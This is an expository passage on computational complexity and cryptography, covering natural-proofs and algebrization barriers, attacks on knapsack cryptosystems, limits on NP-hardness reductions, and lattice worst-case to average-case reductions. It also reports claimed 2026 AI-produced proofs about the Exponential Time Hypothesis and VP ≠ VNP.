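For example, researchers proved that circuits of constant depth need more than polynomially many gates to compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. They used the property that fixing all but a certain number of the input bits never makes the function constant. Parity has this property because flipping any free bit flips the output. A random function almost certainly has it too, and a program can check for it by trying every way of fixing the bits.

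Largeness is hard to avoid. Suppose a proof gives every function a score, with at most 1 for a single variable or its negation, and suppose that joining two functions by AND or OR never gives more than the sum of their scores. If some function f scores t, then at least a quarter of all functions score at least t/4. To see why, take a random function g and write

f = (g AND (NOT g XOR f)) OR (NOT g AND (g XOR f)).

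Each of the four pieces is a uniformly random function. If fewer than a quarter of all functions scored t/4 or more, then for some choice of g all four pieces would score below t/4, and f would score less than t. Razborov and Rudich had no comparable theorem for constructivity and relied on the observation that mathematicians rarely know how to work with properties that take longer to check.

Suppose someone finds a natural proof that an NP problem needs more than polynomially many gates. That proof leads to an attack on a pseudorandom generator G that turns a k-bit seed into 2k bits. The attack uses a function built from G with a binary tree. The seed goes at the top, and at each of n levels G expands every string, with the left half of the output going to the left branch and the right half to the right branch. The function's value on an n-bit input is the first bit of the string reached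 by following the input's bits down the tree.

1. Small circuits can compute the tree function, since each input takes only n applications of G. By usefulness, the function never has the property, whatever the seed.
2. By largeness, a random function has the property with probability at least 2^(−cn).
3. By constructivity, a program can check for the property, and so can tell random functions from tree functions.
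4. Replace the outputs of G in the tree with truly random strings, one node at a time. There are fewer than 2ⁿ nodes to replace, so at some node the replacement changes the program's acceptance rate by at least 2^(−cn)/2ⁿ. At that node, the program distinguishes an output of G from 2k random bits.

The attack takes 2^(O(n)) operations, and n can be any small power of k. With n = k^(1/10), it takes 2^(O(k^(1/10))), while the best known attacks on generators based on factoring or discrete logarithms take roughly 2^(k^(1/3)). Therefore, if some generator resists all attacks of size 2^(k^δ), for a fixed δ above 0, natural proofs of strong circuit bounds cannot exist. A mathematician who found such a proof would show that an NP problem is hard, but the same argument would break every pseudorandom generator with far less computation than is conjectured to be necessary.

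Razborov and Rudich proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that no natural proof can show that discrete logarithms require circuits of size 2^(n^ε), for any ε above 0. Multiplying an instance by a random power of g turns it into a random instance, so discrete logarithms are as hard on average as in the worst case. A proof of the 2^(n^ε) bound would therefore guarantee that a standard pseudorandom generator based on discrete logarithms is secure. But if the proof were natural, the property it used would also give an attack on that generator, a contradiction. The theorem doesn't rule out a natural proof of a weaker bound, such as n^(log n), and it doesn't suggest that discrete logarithms are easy.

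The barrier has known gaps. Diagonalization is not natural, because it relies on one function's special ability to simulate a whole class of programs. *Natural Proofs* also does not apply to bounds for monotone circuits (those without NOT gates), where nobody had a workable definition of a random function. *Almost-natural proofs* (2008) shows that the argument fails if largeness is weakened slightly, and that useful properties of this weaker kind provably exist.

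### Algebrization

IP is the class of problems for which an all-powerful prover can convince a sceptical verifier who has only polynomial time and random coin tosses. In the early 1990s, theorists proved that IP equals PSPACE. No relativizing argument could have proved this, because the two classes differ relative to some oracles.

The proof uses arithmetization, which turns logical formulas into polynomials. "x AND y" becomes xy, and "NOT x" becomes 1 − x. The formula "x AND NOT y" becomes x(1 − y), which gives the right answer when x and y are 0 or 1 but also has values at other numbers, such as −12 at x = 3, y = 5. To convince the verifier that a formula is never true, the prover has to show that the formula's polynomial sums to zero over all 2ⁿ inputs of zeros and ones. The verifier replaces the variables with random numbers one at a time, and before each replacement the prover states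 the remaining sum as a polynomial in the next variable. A lying prover has to state a wrong polynomial, which agrees with the right one at only a few points. The prover's claim will therefore almost certainly still be false at the last step, when the verifier checks it by evaluating the formula's polynomial at one random point.

This last step fails if the formula contains queries to an oracle, because the oracle has no answer for an input like x = 3. Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization*, therefore let the verifier query a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the oracle on zeros and ones. If no variable appears in the polynomial to a power above one, multiplying its value at (½, …, ½) by 2ⁿ gives the number of n-bit strings in the oracle's set. One query to the polynomial can therefore give a count that would take 2ⁿ queries to the oracle.

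Aaronson and Wigderson showed that IP = PSPACE and the other known non-relativizing results proved by arithmetization still hold in this setting. P = NP, however, holds in some versions of the setting and fails in others. Theorists had recently combined arithmetization with diagonalization to prove circuit bounds that avoided both earlier barriers, but this result means that this promising combination cannot settle P versus NP on its own. Aaronson and Wigderson also showed that even proving that some NP problem needs more than linearly many gates would require a technique that does not algebrize.

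### What the barriers mean for an attacker

The barriers limit methods of proof and leave open whether the conjectures are true. An attacker might take some comfort from them, because they explain the lack of a hardness proof after fifty years without assuming that the problems are either hard or easy.

Relativization and algebrization restrict anyone trying to prove P = NP by a general argument. They don't restrict someone looking for a fast factoring algorithm, because such an algorithm would still work in the presence of any oracle by ignoring the oracle. A barrier against it would require an oracle with which factoring stays hard, and finding one would amount to proving that factoring is hard. The same is true of lattice problems. Relativization doesn't rule out even a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions, each an OR of at most three variables or their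 negations. Such an algorithm would prove P = NP, but the proof would not relativize, because the reduction from other NP problems to 3-SAT writes out a program's steps as conditions and cannot do this for the answers of an arbitrary oracle. Baker and colleagues recommended studying specific, natural problems, although they were hoping for a proof that P ≠ NP.

The natural proofs barrier does not limit algorithms. If attackers found quasi-polynomial attacks on every pseudorandom generator, the barrier would disappear, and circuit lower bounds might become easier to prove.

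Proving a hardness assumption means ruling out every possible algorithm, including those based on mathematics that nobody has developed yet, whereas a single algorithm can refute it. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Hundreds of papers relied on it. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a subexponential algorithm that also counts the solutions, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Anthropic published a separate refutation hours later. OpenAI had checked its proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formalised proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the checked version has a slightly weaker time bound, which still refutes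 the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to examine the result but warned that their participation did not certify it.

If the result holds, one algorithm has overturned a 27-year-old belief. That belief concerned worst-case hardness, however, and neither company's algorithm is practical. One of the first things Williams asked OpenAI was whether the result affected encryption. By his account in Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, the company had checked and was reasonably sure it did not.

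This asymmetry makes a refutation easier to establish if one exists, but it is not a reason to think that one exists. If factoring is hard, even a superhuman mathematician can't find a fast algorithm for it, because there isn't one.

### Lower bounds of 2025 and 2026

AI systems have also produced claimed proofs that problems are hard. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published independent proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant formulated in 1979. Circuits that add and multiply numbers can compute the determinant of a matrix efficiently, but VP ≠ VNP implies that they cannot efficiently compute the permanent, which has the same formula without the minus signs. Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's Lean proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, though nobody had documented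 a full review by human mathematicians.

VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP. An attacker's program works on bits, so a bound on additions and multiplications of whole numbers doesn't cover everything it can do. Proving VP ≠ VNP also did not require overcoming the natural-proofs barrier that Razborov and Rudich established, which applies to Boolean circuits. Aaronson, in *Arithmetic natural proofs theory is sought*, had pointed out that no comparable barrier explained the failure to prove lower bounds for the permanent. *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds* (2017) explored how far the barrier could be extended to algebraic circuits.

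A less publicised claim does touch a barrier. On 24 November OpenAI released a paper claiming that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^(9/4) arithmetic operations and no fewer. The argument is that faster multiplication would allow impossibly small circuits for checking lists for duplicates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Williams noticed that this limit on duplicate-checking was itself a major new result. The limit is that general Boolean circuits need at least n(log n)^a gates to check a list of n items, for some constant a above 0. All previous bounds for comparable problems had been linear. Checking for duplicates is in P and therefore in NP, and Aaronson and Wigderson had shown that algebrizing techniques cannot prove this kind of bound for such problems. If the proof is correct, some step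 in it must be non-algebrizing. This part had not been fully verified in Lean, and a separate preprint of 4 December stating the bound had not been peer-reviewed.

Theorists can prove much larger bounds for problems far outside NP. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (2025) lists recent proofs that some problems in very large classes need nearly the maximum of about 2ⁿ/n gates. One such class contains the problems that programs can solve in exponential time on average, without ever answering wrongly, if they can toss coins and query an oracle for NP. Breaking a cipher is an NP problem, because anyone can check a proposed key, so these bounds don't show that breaking one is hard.

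Experts disagreed about how close a proof of P ≠ NP now was. Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt one might not be far off. Varun Kanade of Oxford thought a proof would probably need new approaches, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Zamir suggested in Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) that if the chance of resolving the question had been one per cent the day before, it might now be five. All three reacted within days to proofs that few people had had time to understand.

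### What a proof of P ≠ NP would leave unproved

Even if a superhuman mathematician proved P ≠ NP, this would rule out only the first of Impagliazzo's five worlds, Algorithmica, and two of the remaining four have no one-way functions. A proof that one-way functions exist would still leave open whether factoring or any lattice problem gives one.

The proof might also establish very little hardness. P ≠ NP is compatible with an algorithm that solves every NP problem in n^(log₂ log₂ n) steps, which eventually exceeds every polynomial. At n = 2,048 that is about 2³⁸ steps, or five minutes at a billion steps per second. A proof that factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm would leave open the same possibility for factoring. To guarantee the security of 2,048-bit RSA, a mathematician would have to prove that attacks at that size take at least, say, 2¹⁰⁰ steps. By comparison, the new bound for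 duplicate-checking is about 22,500 gates for a list of 2,048 items, taking a = 1 and ignoring any constant factor.

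## Why NP-hardness does not make a cryptosystem secure

Designers who cannot prove that a problem is hard might still want one that is NP-complete, because a fast algorithm for every instance would prove P = NP. Merkle and Hellman seemed to have built a cryptosystem on such a problem in 1978. They used subset sum, the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given target, which Richard Karp had proved NP-complete in 1972. In 1982, Adi Shamir announced a polynomial-time attack that breaks the cryptosystem without solving subset sum in general.

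### The knapsack system

Alice starts with a private list in which each number exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones: 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, 57, 120, 251. Subset sum is easy for such a list, because the largest number that does not exceed the target must be part of the answer. To disguise the list, she picks a multiplier, say 41, and a modulus larger than the list's total of 484, say 491. She multiplies each number by 41, takes the remainder modulo 491 and publishes the results: 82, 123, 287, 83, 248, 373, 10, 471.

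To send the message 10010110, Bob adds the public numbers in the positions of the ones: 82 + 83 + 373 + 10 = 548. Alice multiplies 548 by 12, which undoes the multiplication by 41 because 41 × 12 = 492, or 1 modulo 491. The result, 6,576, is 193 modulo 491, the sum of the private numbers in the same positions. She subtracts 120, leaving 73, then 57, leaving 16, then 14, leaving 2, and then 2, leaving 0. These numbers are in positions 7, 6, 4 and 1, so the message was 10010110.

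Merkle and Hellman suggested lists of 100 numbers, each about 200 bits long. Eve could not hope to try all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets.

### Shamir's attack

Write q for the modulus, u for the number that undoes the multiplier, aᵢ for the private numbers and bᵢ for the public ones. Then aᵢ = u·bᵢ − kᵢ·q for some whole number kᵢ, and dividing by bᵢ·q gives

u/q − kᵢ/bᵢ = aᵢ/(bᵢ·q).

At the suggested sizes, the first private numbers are around 2¹⁰⁰ and q is around 2²⁰². The right-hand side is tiny for these numbers, so the fractions k₁/b₁, k₂/b₂ and so on are almost equal to the unknown u/q. Eve looks for whole numbers k₁ to k₄ that make the first four fractions nearly equal. Hendrik Lenstra had recently found an algorithm that solves such problems in polynomial time when the number of unknowns is fixed. If Alice has shuffled her list, Eve tries every choice of four numbers, which multiplies the work by at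 most about n⁴.

Eve now knows u/q to high precision, and she doesn't need Alice's exact values. In the example, any fraction strictly between 1/41 and 11/450 works. Alice's is 12/491, but Eve might pick 13/532. Multiplying the public numbers by 13 modulo 532 gives 2, 3, 7, 15, 32, 61, 130, 271, another list where each number exceeds the sum of the earlier ones. The same multiplication turns the ciphertext 548 into 208 = 130 + 61 + 15 + 2, and Eve reads the same message.

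Merkle offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a version that repeats the disguise with several multipliers and moduli. Ernest Brickell won the money in 1984 with an attack that broke 40 rounds of disguise in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer.

### Low-density attacks

Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko found an attack that does not require removing the disguise. It depends on the density of the list, which is the number of entries, n, divided by the length in bits of the largest entry. For each public number bᵢ, Eve forms a vector with a 1 in position i and M·bᵢ in an extra last position, where M is a large constant. She forms one more vector with −M·s in the last position, where s is the ciphertext. If she adds this vector to the vectors for the correct subset, the last entry cancels and only zeros and ones remain. The message is therefore a vector of length at most √n in the lattice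 that these vectors generate.

Other short vectors are rare when the density is low. In 1985 Lagarias and Odlyzko proved that for almost all lists with density below 0.6463, the shortest vector reveals the subset. Matthijs Coster and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9408 in 1992 by shifting the lattice so that the message vector has entries of ±½ instead of 0 and 1, which makes the vector shorter. The lists suggested for Merkle–Hellman have a density of about 0.5.

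Designers can raise the density only slightly above 1, because unique decryption requires all 2ⁿ subsets to have different sums, and no sum can exceed n times the largest entry.

The attack is limited because finding the shortest vector is hard in high dimensions, and fast lattice algorithms find only fairly short vectors. Vadim Lyubashevsky, Adriana Palacio and Gil Segev later built public-key encryption that is provably as hard to break as random subset sum is to solve, although Fernandez notes that the densities it uses are close to those where lattice attacks work.

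None of these attacks conflicts with the NP-completeness of subset sum. The textbook reduction from 3-SAT turns v variables and m conditions into 2(v + m) numbers of v + m decimal digits each, which gives a density of about 0.60. This is below both thresholds, but the theorems hold for almost all lists of a given density, not every list, and lists that encode logical formulas may be among the exceptions.

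### Chor–Rivest and other disguises

In 1984, Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest presented a system that avoided the density threshold. They allowed only messages with a fixed number h of ones, so that sums could be unique even at a higher density. The public numbers are disguised discrete logarithms of the p elements t, t + 1, ..., t + p − 1 in a finite field with p^h elements. Adding h of these logarithms gives the logarithm of the product of the corresponding elements. Alice exponentiates to recover the product, which is a polynomial in t, and finds its roots to identify the elements Bob chose. With p = 197 and h = 24, the density is about 1.08.

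To create her key, Alice has to compute discrete logarithms in this field. Chor and Rivest therefore suggested fields where this is feasible, in which h has many divisors. Such fields contain many smaller fields, and in 1998 Serge Vaudenay used the smaller fields to recover equivalent private keys for all the parameters Chor and Rivest had suggested.

Multivariate signatures use another NP-hard problem, solving systems of quadratic equations over a finite field. The signer starts with a system that is easy to solve and disguises it with secret linear maps. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's competition. According to Fernandez, the attack takes an average of 53 hours on a laptop at the lowest security level. The unbalanced oil-and-vinegar scheme, which Rainbow extends, uses a similar disguise that has resisted attack for more than 25 years. McEliece's encryption system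 also disguises easy instances of an NP-complete problem, decoding linear codes.

In all these systems, the attacker faces a special kind of instance that the owner of the key can solve, so the NP-hardness of the general problem does not guarantee that the system is hard to break. A proof that breaking the cryptosystem itself is NP-hard would be a stronger guarantee, but even this can fail to provide security if it applies only to the keys that are hardest to break. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2013) describes a cryptosystem, designed by Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi, for which it is NP-hard to break every key. Abraham Lempel showed that an attacker can still break most keys.

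### Limits on reductions from NP-complete problems

To base a cryptosystem's security on NP-hardness, cryptographers would need a reduction that turns any algorithm for random instances into an algorithm for every instance of an NP-complete problem. Four results show that certain kinds of reduction would have consequences that most theorists consider very unlikely. A reduction is non-adaptive if it chooses all its queries to the attacker before receiving any answers. NP = coNP would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof of unsatisfiability. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes above NP, each containing the one before, built by alternating "there exists" and "for all". It collapses if the classes stop growing at some level.

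| Result | Reductions from an NP-complete problem that it covers | What follows if one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Brassard (1979) | To breaking public-key encryption where each ciphertext has exactly one plaintext, even with adaptive queries | NP = coNP |
| Feigenbaum and Fortnow (1993) | Non-adaptive, where the distribution of each query depends only on the input's length | The hierarchy collapses to its third level |
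| Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006) | All non-adaptive reductions to an NP problem on efficiently generated random instances | The hierarchy collapses to its third level |
| Akavia and co-authors (2006) | All non-adaptive reductions to inverting a one-way function on random inputs | The hierarchy collapses to its second level |

Gilles Brassard's argument starts from a reduction that solves 3-SAT with the help of someone who can decrypt. A proof that a formula is unsatisfiable then consists of the reduction's complete run and the plaintext for each ciphertext it submits. A checker can encrypt each plaintext again to confirm that it is correct, then rerun the reduction to check that it outputs "unsatisfiable". The argument assumes that the reduction submits only genuine keys and ciphertexts. Goldreich and Shafi Goldwasser later proved the same result under weaker conditions.

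Few theorists believe that factoring is NP-complete, for much the same reason. The full factorisation of N proves the answer to "does N have a prime factor below k?", whether it is yes or no. For instance, 77 = 7 × 11 proves that 77 has no prime factor below 7, and a computer can quickly check that 7 and 11 are prime. If this problem were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have short proofs for its "no" answers too, and NP would equal coNP, which few theorists believe but nobody has disproved. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, if it holds, removes another reason for doubting that factoring is NP-complete, which was that factoring has a subexponential algorithm while 3-SAT apparently did not.

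Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow had to handle problems whose "no" answers have no obvious proof. Suppose a reduction makes ten queries, each of which looks like a random instance, and 30% of random instances have the answer yes. A verifier who knows this percentage can run the reduction 10,000 times and ask an all-powerful prover for the answers, with a proof for each yes. Because of these proofs, the prover can lie only by reporting a yes as a no. The verifier expects about 3,000 yeses in each of the ten query positions and rejects if any position has fewer than 2,850. The true number is almost never above 3,150, so the prover can hide at most about 300 per position. These lies spoil at most about 3,000 of the 10,000 runs, so the verifier can trust the majority result. An NP-complete problem with such a reduction would therefore have interactive proofs for its "no" answers.

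Discrete logarithms have a reduction of this kind to random instances, which is evidence that they are not NP-complete. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan extended the argument to queries whose distribution depends on the formula. Their verifier mixes the reduction's queries with ordinary random instances, so the prover can't tell which false answers would help.

Adaptive reductions remain possible in general. Adi Akavia and her co-authors also claimed to rule them out for one-way functions where a verifier can check how many preimages an output has. They retracted this claim in 2010 because of a gap in the proof, and Bogdanov and Christina Brzuska proved it in 2015. Holenstein and Künzler point out that several known reductions for lattice problems are adaptive, but these start from worst-case problems in both NP and coNP, which are unlikely to be NP-hard.

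Reductions that read the attacker's code also remain possible. Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma showed that if some NP problems have no efficient randomized algorithm, then for every efficient algorithm there is an efficient way to generate instances on which it often fails. Their method essentially uses the algorithm itself to search for an instance on which it fails. But the resulting distribution of instances depends on the algorithm, and cryptography needs a single distribution that defeats every attacker.

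### One-way functions and short programs

Recent attempts to close the gap use the problem of how far a string can be compressed. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x within t steps. A string of a million zeros has a short program, but almost all random strings have none much shorter than themselves. Deciding whether Kᵗ(x) is at most s is in NP, because the program serves as the proof and can be checked by running it for t steps. An efficient algorithm for this problem would break every pseudorandom generator, since a 512-bit output from a 256-bit seed can be described in little more than 256 bits.

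In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if computing Kᵗ is mildly hard on average, as stated in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026). Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm computes Kᵗ incorrectly on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough.

Their one-way function takes a length w and a string of n + c bits, where c is a constant. It runs the first w bits as a program for t steps and outputs w together with the result. Anyone who can invert it can find Kᵗ(x) by trying to invert (1, x), (2, x) and so on until they find a preimage. The inverter might fail on some outputs, but if w = Kᵗ(x), the function outputs (w, x) on a random input with probability at least 2^(−n−c)/(n + c). This is only a factor of 2^c·(n + c) below the probability of drawing x at random from the n-bit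 strings, so an inverter that rarely fails gives the right Kᵗ for most random strings.

To derive one-way functions from the worst-case hardness of NP by this route, theorists would have to:

- Prove that estimating Kᵗ is NP-hard. Hu, Lu and Oliveira (2026), in *Hardness of Computing Nondeterministic Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe this as a longstanding open problem. They show that a variant for nondeterministic programs does capture the hardness of NP.
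- Prove that if estimating Kᵗ is hard in the worst case, it is hard on average. Shuichi Hirahara did this in 2018 for an approximate version, but only against algorithms that never give a wrong answer, though they may sometimes answer "don't know".
- Extend the average-case hardness to algorithms that make mistakes without noticing, as the theorem of Liu and Pass requires. Nobody has done this.

Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem does not apply to Hirahara's reduction, because the reduction requires the average-case algorithm to be an actual efficient program. To estimate the complexity of x, the reduction picks k random subsets of the bits of x, writes down the subsets and the parity of each, and runs the algorithm to test whether the resulting string is compressible. If x has a program shorter than k bits by a sufficient margin, the string is compressible and the algorithm never classifies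 it as incompressible. If x is complex and the algorithm failed to recognise the string as incompressible, it would be distinguishing these strings from random ones. It could then be used to reconstruct x from little more than k bits, so x would have a short description after all. Computing x from that description is fast only because the algorithm is fast.

The reconstruction takes more than t steps, so the method only distinguishes strings with a short program that runs in t steps from strings that have no short program even when the time limit is raised to a polynomial in t. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of Heuristica in which the whole polynomial hierarchy is easy on average but not in the worst case. It shows that ruling out this world is equivalent to reducing the larger time limit from a polynomial in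 t to t plus a polynomial in n, for programs that can query problems in the hierarchy. It also proves that no relativizing argument can do this. Ruling out Heuristica would rule out this version, so any proof would have to overcome the same barrier. The best partial result, from Hirahara (2021), is that if the whole hierarchy is easy on average, every problem in it has a worst-case algorithm that takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, which is only slightly better than exponential.

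Liu and Pass have made more progress on the link to one-way functions. Their 2026 paper, *One-Way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, shows that one-way functions exist exactly when it is hard in the worst case to tell incompressible strings from nearly incompressible ones. For 1,024-bit strings, this means telling those with complexity of at least 1,023 from those with complexity between 1,015 and 1,022. If one-way functions could be inverted, an algorithm using the inverter would fail on so few strings that each would have a description more than log n bits shorter than itself, so none would be near the boundary. The result needs no unproven assumption if the programs that describe the strings may toss coins, but otherwise it needs a standard assumption about removing randomness from algorithms. *Hardness Along the Boundary* (Liu and Pass,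 2025) had needed a stronger assumption or a less natural measure of complexity. However, nobody has shown that the boundary problem is NP-hard.

If theorists completed every step, they would rule out Heuristica and Pessiland, and one-way functions would exist as long as P ≠ NP holds in a slightly stronger form that allows for randomized algorithms. That result still would not show that RSA, Bitcoin's signatures, ML-KEM or AES are secure, because none of them uses a function built from Kᵗ.

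An attacker needs to solve only the instances that these systems' key generators produce, which does not require an algorithm for an NP-complete problem. Shor's algorithm would break RSA on a large quantum computer, but nobody has found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for any NP-complete problem. A mathematician who found a fast factoring algorithm for conventional computers could also break RSA without resolving whether P equals NP.

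## Worst-case to average-case reductions for lattices

For some lattice problems, anyone who can solve random instances can also solve the hardest instances of a related problem. Miklós Ajtai proved the first theorem of this kind in 1996, and Oded Regev proved one for learning with errors (LWE) in 2005. ML-KEM is based on a structured form of LWE. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for factoring.

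### Lattice problems

A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of n independent vectors, which form a basis. Every lattice has many bases, and a lattice can contain short vectors even when the vectors in a given basis are long. For example, (7, 5) and (10, 7) generate every point in the plane with whole-number coordinates, because 7·(7, 5) − 5·(10, 7) = (−1, 0) and 10·(7, 5) − 7·(10, 7) = (0, 1). Short vectors are easy to find in two dimensions, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently in hundreds of dimensions.

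The standard problems allow an approximation factor γ:

- Approximate shortest vector problem (SVP): find a nonzero lattice vector at most γ times as long as the shortest one.
- GapSVP: estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector to within a factor γ.
- Shortest independent vectors problem (SIVP): find n independent lattice vectors, the longest of which is at most γ times as long as it has to be.

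The difficulty depends on γ. Finding the exact shortest vector is NP-hard under randomized reductions. The LLL algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász runs in polynomial time but guarantees only γ = 2^((n−1)/2). Cryptography relies on factors in between, such as n or n^1.5, for which the best known algorithms take exponential time even on a quantum computer.

### Random instances

In the short integer solution problem (SIS), the attacker receives random vectors of n numbers modulo q and must find a combination with small coefficients, not all zero, that sums to zero. Given (3, 8), (11, 4), (5, 2) and (9, 7) modulo 17, one solution is the sum of the first, third and fourth vectors, which is (17, 17), or zero modulo 17. Finding a solution amounts to finding a short vector in a random lattice. Some hash functions and signature schemes are based on SIS.

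Regev's survey *The Learning with Errors Problem* gives an example of LWE modulo 17, in which each right-hand side is off by at most 1:

- 14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8
- 13s₁ + 14s₂ + 14s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 16
- 6s₁ + 10s₂ + 13s₃ + s₄ ≈ 3
- 10s₁ + 4s₂ + 12s₃ + 16s₄ ≈ 12
- 9s₁ + 5s₂ + 9s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 9

The secret is (0, 13, 9, 11). Ignoring the errors and solving the first four equations exactly gives (0, 9, 1, 2), which is off by 6 in the fifth equation. With four unknowns, an attacker can try all 83,521 possible secrets, but this quickly becomes infeasible as n grows.

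An LWE equation consists of a random vector a and the number b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e modulo q, where ⟨a, s⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of a and s. The error e is a rounded sample from a bell curve with standard deviation αq/√(2π), or about 0.4αq, where α is the noise rate.

### Ajtai's theorem

Ajtai proved that an efficient algorithm for random SIS instances would solve SIVP and GapSVP on every n-dimensional lattice to within a polynomial factor. Later estimates put the exponent in his original proof at about 8. Daniele Micciancio and Regev lowered the factor to Õ(n), which means n times some power of log n. The argument, in its later form, goes as follows:

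1. Start with n independent lattice vectors, the longest of length r. LLL can supply them. They span a slanted box, and copies of this box tile the space.
2. Pick a random noise vector that is much shorter than r but long enough to blur the lattice, so that its position relative to the lattice is almost uniformly random.
3. Shift the noise vector by a lattice vector so that it lands in the box. Divide every edge of the box into q parts and record which small box it landed in. This gives n numbers modulo q, which are almost uniformly random whatever the lattice is.
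4. Repeat this many times and give the recorded vectors to the SIS solver, which returns small coefficients that make them sum to zero modulo q.
5. Combine the corners of the small boxes using the same coefficients. Because the sum is zero modulo q, the result is a lattice vector. Each noise vector differs from its corner only by a lattice vector and a small offset, so combining the noise vectors minus their offsets also gives a lattice vector, and this one is short.
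6. Collect n independent vectors of length at most r/2 in this way, and start again with those.

The process stops when r is so close to the minimum that no noise vector can both blur the lattice and be much shorter than r. The solver can't fail only on difficult lattices, because its input has nearly the same distribution for every lattice.

### Regev's theorem

Regev's theorem requires αq > 2√n, so the errors cannot be too small. An efficient algorithm for LWE would then give an efficient quantum algorithm that solves GapSVP and SIVP to within a factor of Õ(n/α) on every n-dimensional lattice. For the encryption scheme in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024), the latest version of the 2005 paper, the factor is Õ(n^1.5).

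The reduction uses the dual lattice, which contains every vector whose inner product with each vector of the original lattice is an integer. It starts with random lattice vectors drawn from a very wide bell curve, which are easy to generate. It then narrows the curve over repeated rounds, each with two parts.

In the first part, the LWE solver helps find the dual lattice point v nearest to a given point x. Take the lattice of all points in the plane with whole-number coordinates, which is its own dual, and let q = 17. Suppose x = (30.1, 4.9), so v = (30, 5), and one of the random lattice vectors is y = (20, −12). Reducing y modulo 17 gives a = (3, 5). The inner product of x and y is 543.2, which rounds to 543, or 16 modulo 17. The secret s is v modulo 17, which is (13, 5), so ⟨a, s⟩ = 13 modulo 17 and (a, 16) is an LWE equation with an error of 3. Other random vectors give more equations,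 from which the solver finds s. Subtracting s from x and dividing by 17 gives a point near (1, 0), and repeating the process on that point gives the next digits of v in base 17. Rounding x would have been enough to find v in this lattice, but the method works for any lattice.

The second part needs a quantum computer, which prepares a superposition of dual lattice points, each with some noise added. The computer must then erase the record of which lattice point each noisy point came from. It can do this only if it can recompute the lattice point from the noisy one, which the first part makes possible. A Fourier transform and a measurement then produce a vector of the original lattice, drawn from a bell curve less than half as wide as in the previous round. After about 3n rounds, the vectors are short enough to solve SIVP.

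Regev explains why he couldn't use an ordinary computer for the second part. The only apparent way to make a suitable query is to pick a lattice point and add noise to it, but then the answer is a point one already knows.

### Peikert's classical reduction

In 2009 Chris Peikert found a classical use for such queries. He adds noise of various lengths to lattice points and checks whether the solver can recover the points. The solver must succeed when the noise is much shorter than the shortest lattice vector. It must sometimes fail when the noise is more than about √n times as long as that vector, because several lattice points could have produced the same query. The noise length at which failures begin gives an estimate of the shortest vector's length, which solves GapSVP.

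This method can't be repeated to make vectors shorter, so it doesn't solve SIVP. It also requires a modulus of at least about 2^(n/2), unless one assumes that GapSVP stays hard even for someone who has an unusually good basis. In 2013 Zvika Brakerski and co-authors reduced the modulus to a polynomial but increased the dimension from n to about n·log₂ q, which is about n²/2 when the original modulus q is 2^(n/2). A classical guarantee for LWE in dimension 768 therefore concerns lattices of dimension about 39, in which a laptop can find the shortest vector.

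### What the reductions rule out

Key generators for other systems have to avoid weak keys, such as an RSA modulus that is easy to factor because its two primes are too close together. The lattice reductions show that LWE has no class of weak keys that makes up a noticeable share of all keys, unless quantum computers can efficiently solve GapSVP and SIVP on every lattice at the stated approximation factor.

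Suppose an attacker could distinguish LWE equations from random ones for only one secret in n³. Given equations with any secret s, she could pick a random vector t and add ⟨a, t⟩ to each right-hand side. This changes the secret to s + t, which is uniformly random, so after about n³ attempts she would probably hit a secret that her method handles. Regev also showed how an attacker who can distinguish LWE equations from random ones can recover s when q is a prime of polynomial size. To find s₁, she guesses a value k, adds a random number r to the first entry of each a, and adds r·k to b. If k = s₁, the equations are still LWE equations with the same secret. Otherwise, they are uniformly random.

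The guarantee depends on Regev's conjecture that no efficient quantum algorithm can approximate lattice problems to within polynomial factors. He wrote that the only evidence for it was the absence of quantum algorithms that beat classical ones. His theorem could also be used to refute the conjecture, since an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for these lattice problems. In his survey, he says this was his original motivation.

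### Why the worst case is probably not NP-hard

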